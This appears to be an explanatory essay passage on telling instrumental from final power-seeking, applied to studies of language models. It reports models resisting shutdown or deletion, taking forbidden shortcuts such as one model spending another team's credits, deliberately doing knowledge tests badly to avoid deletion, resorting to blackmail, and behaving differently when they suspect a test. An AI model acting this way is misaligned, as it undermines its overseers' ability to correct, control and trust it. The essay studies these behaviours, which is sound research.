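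An observer could distinguish the explanations by seeing what the person chooses when they care less about next year, but not by watching the same choice a thousand more times. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if an observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two environments, that differ enough, only one reward function fits, apart from an added constant. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of experiments.

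### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that the observer knows how it errs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models an agent as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The miser may love money and plan well, or hate money and reliably do the opposite of what would get rid of it. The miser may also want nothing and have a planner that saves regardless, which is close to acting from habit.

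Looking for the simplest explanation, as most people would, gives little reason to reject the money-hating miser as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any planner and reward function that fit the agent's behaviour, a little code can generate that behaviour, and a little more can turn it into the description on which the agent wants nothing. This empty description is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so a miser who hates money and plans backwards is about as simple an explanation as one who loves money and plans well.

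A realistic description of a person is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic description is longer, and their proofs assume a reasonable programming language.

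Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove this ambiguity. If the miser turns down a free school, perhaps the miser wanted it and misjudged the offer. An observer therefore needs some assumption about what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them. For the interventions that follow, it is enough to assume that the agent understands its options and doesn't systematically choose the ones that defeat its goal.

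### Four interventions

A third agent reinvests from habit. It once set up a standing order that returns all interest to the account, and like the squirrels that bury nuts, it has no purpose in mind for what it stores. It too has 673 in year 20.

One way to tell the investor, the miser and the agent acting from habit apart is to offer them the investor's final goal directly. In year 10, when each agent has 259, a benefactor offers to take the whole fund and in return build, in year 20, the school that 800 would buy. The investor accepts because it expects to have only 673 by then. The miser refuses, and the agent acting from habit ignores the offer. This test works only if the observer guesses the right goal and makes a good enough offer, since the investor would also refuse a hospital or a school worth 500.

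Another test is to cut the link between the resources and the goal. Suppose the government bans private money from schools. The investor then has no reason to save, unless the money also serves some other aim or the ban looks temporary. The miser and the agent acting from habit keep saving. This test needs a less exact guess than the offer does, because the observer can cut several links in turn and see which one matters.

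The observer can also change how hard it is to gain power. Suppose another bank offers 12% a year to anyone who fills in a form. Over twenty years that would turn 100 into 965, so the miser and the investor both move their money, while the agent acting from habit leaves it where it is. This test shows whether an agent responds to what it would gain, but it doesn't distinguish the miser from the investor.

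Finally, the observer can shorten the horizon. Suppose the state will confiscate all savings at the end of year 5. An investor who values each pound's worth of school equally, whenever it is built, spends the 161 just before the deadline. The miser holds on to the money until the last moment, since spending it early would only mean owning less for longer, and the standing order continues. But the miser and the investor would both have reason to prevent the confiscation if they could, the investor because a school worth 673 is better than one worth 161. Resistance to the deadline is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants money for its own sake.

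| Intervention | Miser | Investor | Agent acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a school worth 800 for the whole fund | Refuses | Accepts | Ignores the offer |
| Ban private money from schools | Keeps saving | Stops, unless the money has another use | Keeps saving |
| Offer 12% interest elsewhere | Moves the money | Moves the money | Leaves it where it is |
| Confiscate all savings after year 5 | Holds on until the end | Builds a smaller school in time | Keeps saving until the end |

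The ban and the better interest rate together distinguish all three agents, though no single row does. Only the investor stops after the ban, and of the other two, only the miser moves to the other bank.

Real agents often want power both for itself and as a means. A saver who has grown fond of the money might refuse a school worth 800 but accept one worth 1,500, and the extra value needed to persuade the saver would measure that fondness. An agent may also guess what the observer is trying to find out. A miser who wants a reputation for generosity might accept the school because someone is watching.

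### Shortcuts in office tasks

Experimenters can apply these interventions to language models by running the same task many times with one detail changed. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks with unrelated objectives, such as auditing a ledger, continuing a software release and resolving support tickets. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, normally against the rules, that gained resources, kept the agent or its work running, or got around some other limit. Each model did every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

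Comparing two versions of the test shows what happens when taking resources no longer helps with the task. The rules permitted the shortcut in both versions, but it was useful in only one. The models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped (17 of 210) and about 0.5% when it didn't (1 of 210). A model that wanted the resources for their own sake, or took them out of habit, should have taken them about equally often in both. Because the counts are so small, the sizes of these rates are rough.

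Blocking the official procedure, so that following the rules meant failing the task, had the largest effect. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Even with the procedure blocked, the models avoided the shortcut in 173 runs. In one blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported a budget shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1 covered the shortfall with another team's credits.

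The behaviour also varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed every case and found that 83 clearly served the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official procedure first. This fits wanting power as a means much better than wanting it for itself. It shows that some models treat resources and continued operation as means to their current task, but not that they have any longer-term goal these would serve.

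### Unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025) re-examined a shutdown test by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. The original results had looked like evidence of a drive to survive. In the test, asking for the next maths problem triggers the shutdown. The DeepMind researchers repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the instructions and timing and usually running each version 1,000 times.

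| Version of the test | Share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and news that a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

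The 7% figure overstates the problem, because the researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply. Many of the failures were attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. Whenever the model failed to comply after the warning, its written reasoning was that it had to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. It had two conflicting instructions and was not told which took priority.

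The test in the last row is similar to offering the model its final goal directly. Once the model had done what the user asked, it had no further reason to stay on, and it always complied. In the row above, a model that valued survival would have more to lose, yet compliance stayed at 100%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also found that Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well than theirs.

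In an online discussion of the results, one critic argued that the resistance was still instrumental convergence. In the critic's view, the model had worked out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, as the thesis predicts, and the clearer instructions merely outweighed that reasoning. A defender of the investigation distinguished a narrow form, in which a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general form, in which training has inclined it to preserve itself whatever the task. The defender argued that the narrow form and ordinary obedience explain all the results, so the test is no evidence for the general form. The critic saw no need for a separate general form, since a model that reasons this way about many tasks will resist shutdown in many situations.

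That dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept that the model treated staying switched on as a means. They disagree about how far the same reasoning will spread as models take on longer tasks, which an experiment with a few maths problems can't show.

### Whose interests the resistance protects

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found cases that are harder to explain by unfinished work. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an AI agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, give up computing power or report its own fault. They counted an agent as showing self-preservation if it tried to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. Agents did so in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the nine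 types of decision, agents most often resisted giving up access or computing power, at 69%.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Most of the scenarios combined several pressures, such as permanent deletion, no one reviewing the agent's conduct, and a person who stopped replying after handing over the decision. Zhang and colleagues also counted handing the decision back to the person as delay. Handing it back may often be sensible, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 43% of its cases.

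Removing one pressure at a time gives the more useful results. The table shows the share of all runs in which an agent resisted and gave its own fate, or the task, as its main reason.

| Change to the scenario | Cites its own fate | Cites the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| Restriction instead of permanent deletion | 3% | 12% |
| Others can cover the work without the agent | 10% | 6% |
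| A better successor is ready | 9% | 9% |

Arranging for the work to be done without the agent halves the cases of resistance in which agents cite the task, as one would expect if they wanted to stay on as a means to finishing it. The cases in which agents cite their own fate don't change. If those agents wanted to survive only so that the job would get done, a working substitute or a better successor should have made them resist less.

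An agent's account of its reasons may be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that present the same decision but differ in who is made worse off.

| Decision | Share showing self-preservation | Share in the comparison case |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a knowledge test | 24% if a high score leads to the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
| Labelling data for a lie detector | 21% if it will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
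| Uninstalling itself and deleting its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
| Applying a cost cut to a service that should go | 64% if the service is an ordinary tool | 51% if it is the agent |

In the top two rows, agents did the task badly more often when doing it well would harm or constrain them, which suggests some concern with their own fate. The bottom two rows suggest a different motive, because agents resisted deletion far more when other people depended on what they held, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. (The difference between 64% and 51% could be due to chance.) An observer who saw only the agent protecting itself from the cost cut would probably have inferred a survival drive.

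Even the top two rows don't show that survival is a final goal. Survival could be a means to aims that go beyond the current job. The agent may also be repeating a pattern from its training data, which is full of characters who try not to die. University of California researchers gave a similar explanation for experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, suggesting that the models may have picked up from human data the impulse to protect loved ones and strangers (Fortune, 2026). If so, these models would be closer to the agent with the standing order than to the miser or the investor, although a learned pattern can also be sensitive to details such as whether deletion is permanent.

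Tracking a model through training gives some further evidence about where such patterns come from. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3, a small open model, from its training and measured how often the answers expressed reasoning in favour of things like avoiding shutdown or deceiving overseers. The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in the stage that rewards answers a program can check, and ended at 11.8%.

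If training for reward steadily strengthened a general tendency to seek power, the rate should have kept rising. The answers are weak evidence about conduct, because the model only wrote text and could gain nothing by it. The two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues say that such answers do not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

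### Models that suspect a test

All these inferences assume that the model believes its situation is real. If it suspects a test, good behaviour may show only that it knows what the testers want, and bad behaviour may be part of what it thinks is a game. In the shutdown test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs where it received no warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number where it was warned and still failed to comply. If a model believes the challenge is to get past the shutdown message, its behaviour is very weak evidence of how it would treat a genuine one.

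Suspecting a test seems to change behaviour more in some experiments than in others. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Aengus Lynch and others in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was an evaluation. The runs were grouped by what the model stated, not assigned at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' own scenarios, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote in at least 95% of the runs with saved reasoning that they were probably in a test, and still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them.

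Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness of being tested is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour. That is reasonable, but we still can't infer from the tests how a model would behave in real situations. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may resist deletion as though playing a part, and it might resist more or less if it believed the threat was real.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by making their tasks ordinary and leaving out threats to the model. They found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, ten of which did not involve the shortcut, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Their rate of 5.1% isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 26.4%, because the two benchmarks count different behaviour under different pressures.

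Experimenters also find worrying behaviour by looking for it, so how often it occurs in normal use is unclear, as the UK AI Security Institute has pointed out. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence favours it but has serious gaps. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The paper adds that this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous behaviour, because a fully realistic test would itself be irresponsible.
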